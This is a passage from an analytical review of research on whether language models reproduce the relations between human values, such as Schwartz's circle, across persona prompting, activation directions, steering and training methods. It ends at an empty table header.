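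Some models produced a circle even when the prompt didn't name a value. Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, had differences of 0.12 to 0.23 when the prompt gave just a title and surname. GPT-4 did about as well with characters it had written (0.22 to 0.25) as with an emphasised value (0.22 to 0.23). These prompts may still have hinted at values. One of the written characters is a marketing manager who loves time with her friends and family and is "always up for a challenge". A surname could lead a model to use ethnic stereotypes, and the map could then resemble the human one even if the individual answers were caricatures. Surnames helped Gemini 1.0 Pro little, and its differences were 0.57 and 0.71.

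The poor results with the plain prompt are hard to interpret because nothing in that prompt distinguishes one session from the next. It is like giving one person the same questionnaire 300 times. Any correlations then come from inconsistencies in one respondent's answers, which need not follow the pattern of differences between people.

### Newer models in the same role

The six models date from 2023 and 2024. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) repeated the experiment on seven open models, including two that OpenAI released in 2025 and Qwen3-235B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their prompts were more explicit. In one, they asked the model to imagine being a person who greatly values power, and explained that this meant social status, prestige and control over people and resources.

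They used an older questionnaire with ten values and reported similarity, which is 1 minus the difference. The scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, whereas random maps of ten values would average 0.17. On the same scale, the earlier models had scored 0.77 to 0.90 with one value emphasised. Newer models were therefore no better at this, and larger ones were not consistently better. Llama-3-70B, from 2024, scored up to 0.88, while the larger of the two OpenAI models scored up to 0.80.

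The mix of respondents also affected how closely the results matched human data. By one estimate, 53% of people have no single dominant value. Yehudai and colleagues got the closest match (0.83 on average) when they used a model with no value prompt to represent these people and weighted the ten value prompts by how common each dominant value is. Weighting the ten prompts equally gave an average of 0.79, so human survey data contributed slightly to the human-like result.

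This is reasonably strong evidence that models can reproduce the circle when they play people with stated priorities, but it provides little evidence about the priorities or trade-offs of a model with no assigned role.

### Sorting 140 statements

Questionnaires also let a model rate every value highly. Zheng and colleagues prevented this with Q methodology, a technique for studying viewpoints in which each participant sorts the same statements into a fixed number of places. They wrote 140 moral statements in English and asked how far each was worth prioritising as a general principle. Every participant had to fill nine columns like this:

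| Column | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 28 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

The researchers recruited 35 human participants through personal networks. They lived in 22 countries, and all but four were under 35. Twelve models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families did the same task, except that each model ranked all 140 statements from first to last, and a program then put the top eight in the +4 column, the next twelve in the +3 column and so on. Each model did this ten times at each of two temperatures.

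Q methodology applies factor analysis to people instead of questions, so it groups people whose sorts are similar. Zheng and colleagues found three groups, or factors, which they named Empathic Protection (22 people), Civic Decency (8) and Liberty & Accountability (5). They calculated a typical sort for each group, and these sorts barely changed when they repeated the analysis without any one person.

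The names fit the sorts only loosely. In the typical sort for Empathic Protection, the lowest column includes the statement that a society with widespread homelessness and hunger is failing morally. In the one for Liberty & Accountability, it includes the statement that governments should not tightly control what citizens can read. The fixed column sizes may be part of the reason. Most people would accept nearly all of the 140 statements, but they have to put 56 of them in negative columns, including eight in a column labelled "extremely unacceptable". Which statements they put there may depend more on wording or fatigue than on their values.

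Zheng and colleagues made a human map by using each statement's positions in the three typical sorts as its coordinates. For each model map, they took the ten sorts from one model at one temperature and used principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which the sorts differ, to give each statement three coordinates. They compared the maps by Procrustes analysis, this time reported as a correlation, and by correlating the distances between all 9,730 pairs of statements. The table gives some of the results at temperature 0.

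| Model | Procrustes | Distance correlation | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.372 | 0.105 | 0.473 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.371 | 0.176 | 0.599 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.277 | 0.032 | 0.546 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.728 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.065 | −0.033 | 0.997 |
| Qwen3-32B | Undefined | Undefined | 1.000 |

The scores for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 in the first two columns include the best score of any model on each metric. A distance correlation of 0.176 means that the distances on one map account for about 3% of the variation in distances on the other. By a rough calculation, two unrelated maps of this size would have a Procrustes score of about 0.12, and none of the Gemini models clearly beat that. Newer models did not do better than older ones. Two Qwen models at both temperatures, and one Gemini model at temperature 0, produced such similar sorts each time that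 the sorts differed in too few ways to make a three-dimensional map.

### Repeated runs are not a population

The human and model maps record different things, so these low scores may not mean that models organise values very differently from people. Two statements are close together on the human map if people with different viewpoints rank them alike, and on a model's map if they move up and down together when the model repeats the task. At temperature 0, these movements come mostly from small incidental differences in computation. The human equivalent would be to have one person sort the statements on ten different days and map the inconsistencies.

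The undefined scores show the problem most clearly, because a model that gave the same ranking every time would have no map, even if that ranking were thoroughly human. Principal component analysis also normally subtracts the average sort before it looks for differences, which removes the priorities a model expresses consistently and leaves only its departures from them. Zheng and colleagues describe their method as symmetric, which is true of the sorting task, except for the way models fill the columns, but not of the maps.

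Repeated runs also vary too little to represent a population. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each of 106 models 150,000 queries across 625 scenarios. They scored the answers on Schwartz's ten values and did the same for about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. Eleven of the 21 models they examined most closely varied less than the people of any single country. On their measure of spread, models ranged from 0.065 for GPT-4.1-mini to 0.480 for Claude Opus 4.6. A map based on repeated runs will therefore rest on very little variation in some models and much more in others.

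About 92% of the distance between models and people in this study came from differences in average scores, so the finding is mainly about priorities. It does not establish whether the values are related to each other in the same way in models as in people.

In one analysis that does not depend on differences between runs, Zheng and colleagues averaged each model's sorts and correlated the average with whichever of the three human factors it resembled most. The median correlation was 0.143 and the highest 0.332, so the models' priorities did not look much like any of the three viewpoints. Another check suggests that some models have no settled priorities to compare. When they reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average sorts under the different wordings correlated at only 0.099 at temperature 0 and 0.302 at the higher temperature. Ranking 140 statements at once is an odd and difficult task,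 and a model might be more consistent if it compared a few at a time.

A fairer comparison would include differences between respondents for both people and models. Researchers could have one model sort the statements in each of 35 roles, or they could treat the 12 models as 12 participants and look for groups among them, as they did with people. The second option would need no new data. Comparing one group of people with another would also help show how high a human score on these metrics can be.

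The 140 statements could not test Schwartz's circle. Forty-two of them express one value, concern for the welfare of everyone in society, while none express stimulation, humility or power over resources. About half of the 140 fall between openness and self-transcendence on the circle. A model could match people on these statements without having learned that novelty and tradition tend to conflict.

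### Value directions inside models

A model's answers can't show whether it uses the relations between values in its processing or only imitates text in which they appear, so some researchers have studied its activations. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model reads and writes text. Many researchers think that concepts correspond to directions in the space of these numbers, so that shifting the activations along one direction makes the output more polite, for example, or more about safety.

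*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) looked for the directions of Schwartz's ten values in the activations of three small open models. The researchers collected the models' answers to thousands of real user queries, and another model labelled which answers expressed a given value. The direction for that value was the average activation of the answers that expressed it minus the average of those that did not. They did this both without special instructions and with an instruction to prioritise the value, and kept what the two directions had in common. They then flattened the ten directions onto a two-dimensional map and fitted it to Schwartz's theoretical circle. The table shows R², the share of the variation that the fit explains, for the values grouped into four poles and for all ten separately. It also shows the scores of randomly chosen directions.

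| Model | Four poles | Random, four | Ten values | Random, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Han and colleagues call the fit for the four poles strong, but four points are easy to fit. By the formula given earlier, a fit to four random points would explain half of the variation on average, and the random directions did slightly better than that. For two of the three models, the value directions were hardly distinguishable from random ones. Only Qwen2.5-7B's value directions fit clearly better than random ones on the ten values, and even their advantage on the four poles is uncertain because the error ranges overlap slightly.

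Han and colleagues also point out that, for the ten values, every model did better than a baseline in which they shuffled the names of the values (about 0.17). This proves little, because random directions, which contain no information about values, also did better than that baseline.

The ten directions are related to each other in some way. In Qwen2.5-7B, two dimensions captured 72.5% of the differences among them, compared with about 22% for ten unrelated directions. The study doesn't establish that the directions follow Schwartz's order. A simpler pattern, such as a contrast between personal ambition and concern for others, could account for much of the 72.5%.

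*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moral foundations also have clearly separate directions inside models, separated in much the same way as in text that people have labelled. The paper calls this organisation "isomorphic to human judgment". It matters whose judgment this is, because the relations between foundations varied by country in surveys. A model could match the labels one group of people gave to texts and still misrepresent how loyalty and care are related in Ghana.

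### Whole moral systems inside models

Other researchers have looked in language models for ethical frameworks instead of single values. These frameworks include utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences for well-being, and deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. If a model represented these frameworks only as degrees of approval, it would have no basis for mapping one to another.

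*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* examined 13 open models and six moral systems. The models distinguished the systems, each of which had its own direction in activation space, but all the directions lay in one small region that tracks endorsement, the model's degree of approval. Substituting one system's direction for another's could still influence the model's judgments, though how well this worked depended on the target system. The region existed before developers trained the models to follow instructions.

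This finding separates what a model knows about moral frameworks from how it makes moral judgments. An AI might accurately describe the difference between duty-based and consequence-based morality, while its own verdicts depend largely on a general approval signal that the two share. A developer who tried to make it weigh duties more heavily could then change how readily it approves of things in general. The study found that attempts to steer models morally changed approval and the emphasis on particular frameworks at similar rates.

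Such findings depend on the texts researchers use to locate the frameworks. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on five frameworks in six models. A probe for deontology partly worked on scenarios about virtue, while one for commonsense morality failed badly on scenarios about justice. These results seem to show roughly which frameworks the models represent similarly. However, the probes partly relied on surface features of the templates behind the scenarios, so two frameworks may seem related because their scenarios were phrased alike. Repeating the tests on scenarios by different writers would show how many of these relations hold.

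### From answers to actions

People's values predict some of what they do, and Yehudai and colleagues tested whether the same links appear in models. They gave the value-prompted models five more questionnaires, on helping others, donating to charities, personality, everyday behaviour, and a game in which players choose between money for themselves and a contribution to others. They correlated each value with each behaviour and compared the table of correlations with tables from human studies. The average correlation between the model and human tables was 0.59.

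That is lower than the match for the relations among values. The similarity score is a share of variation explained, so a similarity of 0.83 in the value maps is equivalent to a correlation of 0.91 (its square root). Some of the drop probably comes from the human behaviour data, which were drawn from many separate studies. Even so, a model that gets the circle of values nearly right can be much less accurate about what people with those values do.

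The match fell further, to about 0.42, when the prompt showed the model a completed value questionnaire instead of naming a value. This is closer to what an assistant faces in practice, because users seldom state their dominant value. The assistant has to infer their priorities from their answers and requests before it can use the relations between values.

These results all concern what a model says a person would do. Han and colleagues tested behavior more directly with MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that records how often a player seeks power or behaves unethically. Adding the direction for power to a model's activations increased both, while adding the direction for benevolence reduced both. This shows that the directions affect choices as well as answers about values, and that their effects are opposite, as expected for opposed values. But the researchers produced these effects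 by altering the model's activations, so the result does not show that an unaltered model that pursues power in one of these games gives up benevolence to the extent that people would.

Zheng and colleagues cite research by Shen, Clark and Mitra which found that a model's stated values need not match its behaviour in particular situations. They therefore present their own scores as a measure of how models prioritise values, and leave open whether a mismatch with people's priorities predicts harmful behaviour.

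Researchers could test an assistant's actions directly by giving it many ordinary tasks that don't mention values, such as planning opening hours, dividing a budget or answering a complaint. People would record which values each decision served and which it sacrificed. Correlating these records across tasks would show how values relate to each other in the assistant's decisions, and researchers could compare the results with those of people doing the same tasks. The correlations would probably be weak. In the conversations that Koo and colleagues analysed, opposite values correlated at only −0.17, and it takes about 140 decisions to distinguish a correlation of that size from zero with reasonable confidence. Assistants make far more decisions than that every day, so getting people to agree on which values each decision served would be harder than collecting enough decisions.

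## Training and steering methods that use relations between values

Developers can shape a model's answers by training it, which changes its weights, or by steering it, which changes its prompt or activations while it runs. Most pluralistic alignment methods score answers one question or one value at a time, so a model can score well while getting the relations between values wrong. The few methods that use these relations mostly use them to predict or measure the effects of steering, not as a training target.

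### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways a model can be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The term comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer is reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Asked about the day of rest, such a model would present the case for closing the shops, the case for opening them and perhaps a compromise.

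This form holds the set of answers fixed. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly chosen set can create a false balance between strong and weak views, and suggest telling users how much support each answer has. The model can also distort value structure, because a list of answers can be complete without mentioning what would be lost by choosing each one. For example, it could present opening the shops as though this did no harm to tradition.

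A steerably pluralistic model answers from a requested viewpoint, such as that of a value, a school of thought or a group of people. Its answer must match that viewpoint. If a developer steers a model towards tradition and checks only for tradition, the model will pass even if its answers have also started to favour power. Sorensen and colleagues add that broadly defined viewpoints can reduce people to stereotypes.

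A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 70% of the port's residents would open the shops, the model recommends opening them 70% of the time. This is useful for simulating surveys, but Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence that standard alignment training makes models worse at matching a population's answers.

Distributional pluralism fixes how common each answer is, but not which answers the same person gives. Suppose 100 villagers say whether the shops should close on the day of rest and whether the village should invite a travelling fair.

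| | Invite the fair | Don't invite it |
|---|---|---|
| Close the shops | 10 | 40 |
| Open the shops | 40 | 10 |

Half the villagers would close the shops and half would invite the fair. The correlation between the two answers is

(0.10 − 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.50 × 0.50) = −0.6

A model that answers each question in a separate run and says yes half the time matches the villagers perfectly on both questions. But if a developer pairs up its answers, about 25 pairs will fall into each cell and the correlation will be about 0, so the pairs won't show the conflict between tradition and novelty.

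The developer could fix this by putting both questions in one prompt, so that the model has to match all four cells. This becomes impractical with more questions. Ten yes/no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and a national survey sample may have only slightly more people than that.

### Steering several values at once

*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) extends steerable pluralism to how strongly a model expresses a value. A prompt names one or more values and gives each a target strength from −2 (strongly rejects) to +2 (strongly values). The model succeeds if its answer expresses every value at the requested strength. The study tested ten models on 500 prompts and 32 values, including rights and duties as well as Schwartz's values and the moral foundations.

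Measuring strength was a problem in itself. When several language models rated how strongly a text supported a value, from −10 to 10, their ratings often disagreed even about whether the text supported or opposed it (a rate of 48%). Kim and colleagues therefore had a judge model rank each answer among five reference texts with known scores, and repeated this three times with different texts. They converted the rankings to scores with a Plackett–Luce model. For two texts with scores θ₁ and θ₂, this model gives the probability that the judge ranks the first text higher as

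e^θ₁ / (e^θ₁ + e^θ₂)

The new answer gets the score that makes the observed rankings most likely. Ranking reduced disagreement about direction to 29%, which is still high.

Phi-4 and Claude 4 hardly changed when told to reject values such as benevolence, while Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed a lot. When Kim and colleagues steered two values at once, the result depended on how the values were related. The effects roughly added up for similar values, but models tended to favour one value over the other when the two were opposed. For example, when told to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, models often lowered one a lot and the other only a little, or even raised the other slightly.

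With five targets, the value set to +2 dominated. When universalism was set to +2 and benevolence, its neighbour on Schwartz's circle, to −2, benevolence usually ended up near neutral. Setting universalism to +2 could lower conformity even when the prompt asked for more of it.

The study counts these cases as failures of steerability because the values did not reach their targets, but some may be the right result for an AI meant to respect the relations between values. For example, there may be no honest answer about the day of rest that strongly expresses both tradition and stimulation. To score perfectly, a model would have to express both anyway, perhaps by hiding the trade-off. A fairer test would apply the targets to a series of decisions instead of to each answer, because a series can serve opposed values in turn.

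ValueFlow trains an embedding model, which turns texts into points, on relations between values. Kim and colleagues trained it to put texts closer together if they fall under the same branch of a value theory and take the same side. They then used it to build value profiles of 22 American demographic groups from 5% of the data in an opinion survey. Adding these profiles to the prompt raised Phi-4's accuracy in predicting each group's most common answer from 53.2% to 57.8% on average. However, the training changed only the embedding model, not the language models they steered. The theory's branches also show which values belong together, but not which ones conflict.

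### Training on survey answers

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built training data from the joint release of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. They chose 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education, and kept 41 groups of questions about what people ought to do. For each person and group of questions, a language model read the person's answers and wrote five realistic requests for advice. Each request came with a response that fitted the person's answers and one that did not. This produced about 500,000 examples.

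The researchers then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the preferred response in each pair. They tested the copies on 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, a study of middle managers that scores societies on nine dimensions, such as attitudes to hierarchy and planning. Training reduced the average gap between the model's scores and the country's by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Simply telling the model the user's country reduced the gap by at most 6.3%.

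In 66% of comparisons, human evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged the trained model's response more typical of their country than the original model's. The figure for Brazil alone was 58%, which could have been due to chance.

The GLOBE test compares nine averages, so it can't show whether the trained models connect values as people in those countries do. The training data could support such a test because they record which person gave each answer. But training mixes the examples from all 100 people. A woman's views on obedience and divorce become separate examples, and the model can't link them to the same person except through any clues in the scenarios. When two people in a country disagree, their examples also train the model toward opposite answers. Each copy therefore learns something closer to a national average than to the range of outlooks in the country.

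Differences between countries also shrank. The trained copies kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' GLOBE profiles. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, kept 30%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that current training methods partly erase differences present in the data. If the village and the port each had a model trained this way, the two models would probably disagree much less than their residents do.

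### Predicting side effects with a causal graph

If steering one value changes others, a developer would want to know in advance which ones. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict these changes in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* They used a causal graph, in which an arrow from one value to another means changing the first tends to change the second.

They gave two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, questions about 17 values and scored each answer +1, 0 or −1. To make the answers vary, they asked the models to play 100 characters with different jobs and personalities, and also ran them with no character. They also changed the models' activations using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features. They picked the 25 features most active on the words "your values" and made each one 100 times stronger. Combining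 each of these 25 changes with each of the 101 prompts produced 2,525 sets of scores per model.

The Peter–Clark algorithm turned the scores into a graph. It starts with a line between every pair of values and removes a line if its two values are unrelated when other values are held constant. For example, if religiousness and social cynicism were related only through empathy, the line between them would be removed. The algorithm then uses the pattern of the remaining lines to work out the direction of some of them.

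Kang and colleagues tested the graphs on 25 new characters and new questions. When steering changed a value, they measured how often the values downstream of it in the graph also changed, and how often the other values did. They made the same comparison using a reference graph that GPT-4o had written based on Schwartz's theory and common sense.

| Model and method | Predicted values that changed | Same, reference graph | Other values that changed | Same, reference graph |
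|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, characters | 69% | 51% | 56% | 60% |
| Gemma, features | 57% | 43% | 51% | 53% |
| Llama, characters | 57% | 45% | 47% | 50% |
| Llama, features | 74% | 49% | 46% | 55% |

The graphs contained useful information, since values predicted to change did so more often than others in all four cases. The difference was large only for Llama with features (28 percentage points) and was between 6 and 13 points in the other three cases. About half of the values marked as safe in the graphs changed anyway, so a developer could not rely on the graphs to rule out side effects.

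The test also counted changes in either direction. A graph could therefore predict that steering towards novelty would affect tradition without showing whether tradition would rise or fall, and so whether the two values support each other or conflict.

Calling the arrows causal also assumes that steering directly changes only one value. Playing a nun, for example, can raise religiousness and lower interest in money without either change causing the other. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of steering can act on several values at once, and think this explains many of the unexpected changes.

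Kang and colleagues also conclude that the models' value structure remains significantly different from humans'. The experiment can't establish this, because the "human" graph came from GPT-4o, not from data about people. Schwartz's theory describes which values are compatible, not which values cause others, and the 17 "values" included anxiety disorder and social cynicism. The results show that GPT-4o's graph predicted the two models' behaviour less accurately than graphs made from the models' own answers.

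### The Value Alignment Tax

Chen and Shen measured side effects instead of predicting them. A language model wrote 264 everyday scenes, two for each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics. For each scene and each of 56 specific values, such as wealth or politeness, it wrote one action that expressed the value and one that went against it. This gave 29,568 items, of which 9,002 were for testing. Each specific value belongs to one of Schwartz's ten broader values.

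A model rates each action on a five-point scale, which Chen and Shen convert to a number r from −1 to 1. They reverse its sign if the action goes against the value. For sample s, the score E for one of the ten values v is the average over the specific values that belong to it. The effects of steering are then

δₛ(v) = Eₛ(v) after steering − Eₛ(v) before

Gain(v) = average of δₛ(v) over all samples

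To compare side effects between strong and weak interventions, they divide the average shift in another value w by the gain in the target value. If the target is security and it gains 0.20 while stimulation loses 0.05, the side effect on stimulation is −0.25.

Averages can hide values that move together in some scenes and apart in others, so the tax itself uses correlations. R(u, w) is the rank correlation between the shifts in values u and w across samples. The tax on one value, and the index for the whole system of ten values, are

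VAT(u) = √( Σ_w R(u, w)² )

nVAT = √( Σ_u Σ_w R(u, w)² / 10 )

These formulas, as written, can't have produced the published results, which are between about 0.09 and 0.16. Every value correlates perfectly with itself, so the ten diagonal entries of R are all 1, and they alone bring the index to √(10/10) = 1. Chen and Shen must have left out the diagonal, although they mention this only in the caption to a set of heatmaps. Leaving it out is sensible, because including it would have put the scores of all the runs that used prompts in the narrow range of 1.004 to 1.011.

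Without the diagonal, 90 entries remain, and the index is three times their root mean square, a measure of their typical size. An index of 0.12 therefore means that the shifts in two values typically had a correlation of only 0.04. Whether this is more than chance depends on what counts as a sample. Chance alone would produce correlations of about 0.01 if each of the 9,002 test items counts, but about 0.11, more than the study found, if each of the roughly 80 test scenes does. A chance baseline would settle this, but Chen and Shen don't report one. They could get it by shuffling the samples separately for each value and recalculating the index.

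The four models were DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-4B. Larger gains did not come with a higher index. Steering Gemini on hedonism with example decisions in the prompt produced gains of 0.65 to 0.83 and an index of 0.12 or 0.13. For GPT-4o-mini, the gains were 0.06 or less and the index was 0.13 or 0.14.

Chen and Shen also trained Qwen with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They write that fine-tuning achieved higher gains at a modest cost and that DPO's cost rose more steeply, but their figures only partly support this. Fine-tuning had a much higher average gain for stimulation (0.253 against 0.081), but DPO had a higher gain for power (0.093 against −0.011) and a slightly higher one for hedonism. Both methods weakened security when the aim was to strengthen it. DPO's index was higher for power and security and about the same for the other two values.

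A developer might steer a model against power to make it less domineering, but in one of the study's examples, this also makes it less helpful. At a crowded health fair, the model at first offers to guide families to services and watch their children. After steering, it waits quietly and lets the families manage alone.

Chen and Shen argue that the tax recovers Schwartz's circle, because the values with the highest tax, often conformity, tradition and security, sit next to each other on it. This is weak evidence, because VAT(u) is a single number per value and doesn't show which other values moved with it or in which direction. Chen and Shen also note that strong links often joined values far apart on the circle. Correlating the 45 entries of R with the 45 distances between values on the human map would be more informative.

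The index also treats all movement alike because it squares the correlations. It would be 2 for a model whose values moved together exactly as on a perfect circle, with neighbours rising together and opposites moving apart, and 0 for a model whose values moved independently. Chen and Shen suggest that future methods reduce the tax while keeping the gain. Reducing the tax to zero would train a model to treat tradition and novelty as unrelated, which is the opposite of what alignment to value structure requires. A suitable measure would penalise only movement that departs from the human pattern.

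### Links that record which value is wiser

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed the moral graph, which includes relations between values, as a training target in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They tried it with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation.

Each participant picked one of three requests that a chatbot might receive, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. GPT-4 interviewed them about what the chatbot should consider in its response. If someone began with a slogan, GPT-4 asked what they paid attention to in their own choices. The interview produced a "values card", which lists what a person attends to when acting on a value. A participant who began with religious authority might end up with a card about helping the girl find people with more life experience to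 talk to.

To link the cards, GPT-4 wrote stories about a person who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. One value is wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, because the wiser value clarifies what mattered about the other or balances it with something else. The graph includes a link if most participants who judged it agreed that the person had become wiser.

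The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 links. Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, to find the wisest value in each context. PageRank gives a value more credit for being wiser than a highly ranked value than for being wiser than a low-ranked one. The value that women who had considered an abortion mentioned most often was "informed autonomy". As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone choosing the experts. Eighty-nine percent of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair place.

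The graph contained only one small cycle, in which each value is wiser than the next and the last is wiser than the first. This is limited evidence that the values have a consistent order, because the graph links fewer than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs of 85 values. By a rough calculation, even randomly placed links would form only a few short cycles in such a sparse graph. GPT-4 also wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues say more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people.

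The participants were all American, so the method has not been tested on a disagreement as deep as the one over the day of rest. GPT-4 might suggest that "protecting time for families" is wiser than "keeping the old customs" because the first clarifies what the customs are for. People in the port would probably agree, but a villager who believes the day is sacred would reply that the new value leaves out its sacredness, which is the main point.

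Klingefjord and colleagues left training to future work, but described two possible methods. In the first, people or a language model would rate possible responses in each context by how well they follow the winning value. The links between values would determine which value wins, but the model would learn from only one value at a time, so it wouldn't necessarily learn which values lost or what it gave up by not following them. The second method would train the model on the full order of values in each context, which would preserve more of the relations.

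### Similarity judgments as an aid to learning

A model might also learn values faster by using relations between actions. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) studied these relations, measured by how similar people think the actions are. Suppose a household robot steals candy and its owner objects. If the robot represents other kinds of theft as similar, it can avoid them without trying each one.

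In their experiment, a learning program chose among 50 actions with different morality scores. At each of 1,000 steps, it saw ten of the actions, picked one and received a noisy version of that action's score. The program used a fixed table of similarities from a language model, so differences in performance would reflect the table. The researchers recorded the average score and the number of immoral actions the program took while learning.

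They also worked out mathematically why similarity should matter. In the simplest case, the program knows the scores y₁ and y₂ of two actions and has to predict the score of a third. If c is the similarity of the new action to each known one, and p is the similarity of the known actions to each other, the prediction is

c(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + p)

Suppose the owner has scored stealing candy −2 and lying about it −1. Suppose also that people would judge c, the similarity of a new action to each of these, to be 0.6, and p, the similarity between the two, to be 0.5. The predicted score for a new action, such as hiding the wrapper, is then 0.6 × (−3) / 1.5 = −1.2. A robot that underestimates c as 0.2 predicts −0.4 and is much more likely to hide the wrapper. If it instead underestimates p by the same amount, as 0.1, it predicts −1.64. This error is about half as large and, in this case, makes the robot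 more cautious. Wynn and colleagues derive the general result that misjudging how new actions relate to familiar ones does more harm than misjudging how the familiar ones relate to each other.

In experiments on ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness, Wynn and colleagues found that programs with more human-like similarities between actions learned people's judgments faster, took fewer harmful actions while learning and predicted new cases better. This is the most direct evidence that human-like relations can help a system learn values. But they call such similarities helpful, not sufficient. A program can use the similarities to group actions, but it needs its owner's feedback as an anchor to learn which of them are bad.

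The result applies to small choices among fixed actions, so it might not carry over to an assistant that writes its own plans. It also depends on whose similarity judgments the program uses. Villagers may think selling bread on the day of rest resembles working through a funeral, while people in the port may think it resembles selling bread on any other day. A robot that used the port's judgments would take longer to learn what offends the villagers.

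### What a structural training target might look like

None of these studies trains a language model to match human distances between values. The following objective is an illustration, not a published method:

L = L_usual + λ Σ (d_ij − h_ij)²

L_usual is the loss the developer already trains the model to minimise, such as the DPO loss. The sum runs over every pair of values i and j. The human distance h_ij comes from a survey, and d_ij is the corresponding distance in the model. To calculate d_ij, the developer would score many of the model's decisions by how far they serve each value, correlate the scores and convert the correlations into distances. λ sets how much the structure matters relative to L_usual.

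With the four poles, the human distances might be 1.41 for neighbours and 2 for opposites. If a model treated every pair of poles alike, with a distance of 1.63 between them, the penalty would be

4 × (1.63 − 1.41)² + 2 × (1.63 − 2)² ≈ 0.46

Training would reduce this by making the model's decisions reflect the conflict between conservation and openness. It would not penalise the model for lowering openness when it raised conservation, as a method that only minimised the Value Alignment Tax would.

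The penalty would be 0 for a model that had swapped every pole with its opposite, because the square is symmetric. It would also be 0 for a model that put power above everything else, as long as its values varied together as human values do. The developer would need further terms to anchor at least two neighbouring values and set acceptable priorities, and someone would have to choose them. The penalty also doesn't measure what each value requires.

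The distances would be hard to measure during training. With 200 decisions, chance typically shifts a correlation near zero by about 0.07, so each update would need hundreds of scored decisions to avoid training the model on noise. A language model would probably have to do the scoring, and like the one that rated Koo and colleagues' conversations, it might find Schwartz's circle because it had learned the theory from its training data. The penalty would then train the model to fit the scorer's bias. The model could also learn to produce the right pattern only on the kinds of decisions that the developer scores.

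Survey distances also describe how people differ from one another, which need not match how one person's decisions differ. The circle was only faint in the conversations that Koo and colleagues analysed, so an assistant trained to match the survey map might treat values as conflicting more sharply than they do in people's decisions. Distances based on people's decisions in the same tasks would be a better target, but collecting them would cost much more.

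A developer could test whether human distances help by training three copies of a model. The first would use the usual objective, the second would add the penalty with human distances, and the third would add the penalty with the same distances shuffled among the pairs of values. People from several communities would then judge, without knowing which copy was which, how well each identified what their community would lose under different plans. If the second copy did no better than the third, the human distances would have contributed nothing.

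## Deciding what to do when value systems disagree

Even if an AI could identify exactly what each community would lose under a plan, it would still have to decide what to do. The right choice depends partly on whether it is advising a person or acting on their behalf.

### An eldest child with a job offer abroad

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), an audit of whether language models lean towards individualism or collectivism, includes a relevant test prompt. The prompt's writer has a job offer abroad that would transform their future, but is also the eldest child of ageing parents who need regular support. The younger siblings cannot manage alone. Relatives and neighbours say that the eldest has a duty to stay. The parents say they will be fine, though they are visibly struggling.

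Suppose the writer is a woman from the village, the job is in the port, and the AI she consults has a correct mapping between the two moral systems, with anchors from people who have lived in both places. The villagers call what she owes her parents "devotion". The port has no single equivalent, so the mapping divides the word between two of the port's values, care for family and respect for custom.

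With this mapping, the AI can state each side's reasons in terms the other side recognises. The villagers think looking after one's parents in person is part of being a decent eldest child, though they don't think ambition is bad. Her friends in the port agree that parents matter, but they think people should shape their own lives and that a good carer could look after her parents as well as she could. Without the mapping, the AI might describe the dispute as love against selfishness, as some villagers would, or as freedom against guilt, as some of her friends would.

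The AI can also say what each option gives up. The table shows invented effects of three options on the four poles, compared with staying. The last two columns give the sum of each option's effects, weighted by the average importance of each pole in the village or the port.

| Option | Self-transcendence | Conservation | Openness | Self-enhancement | Village total | Port total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
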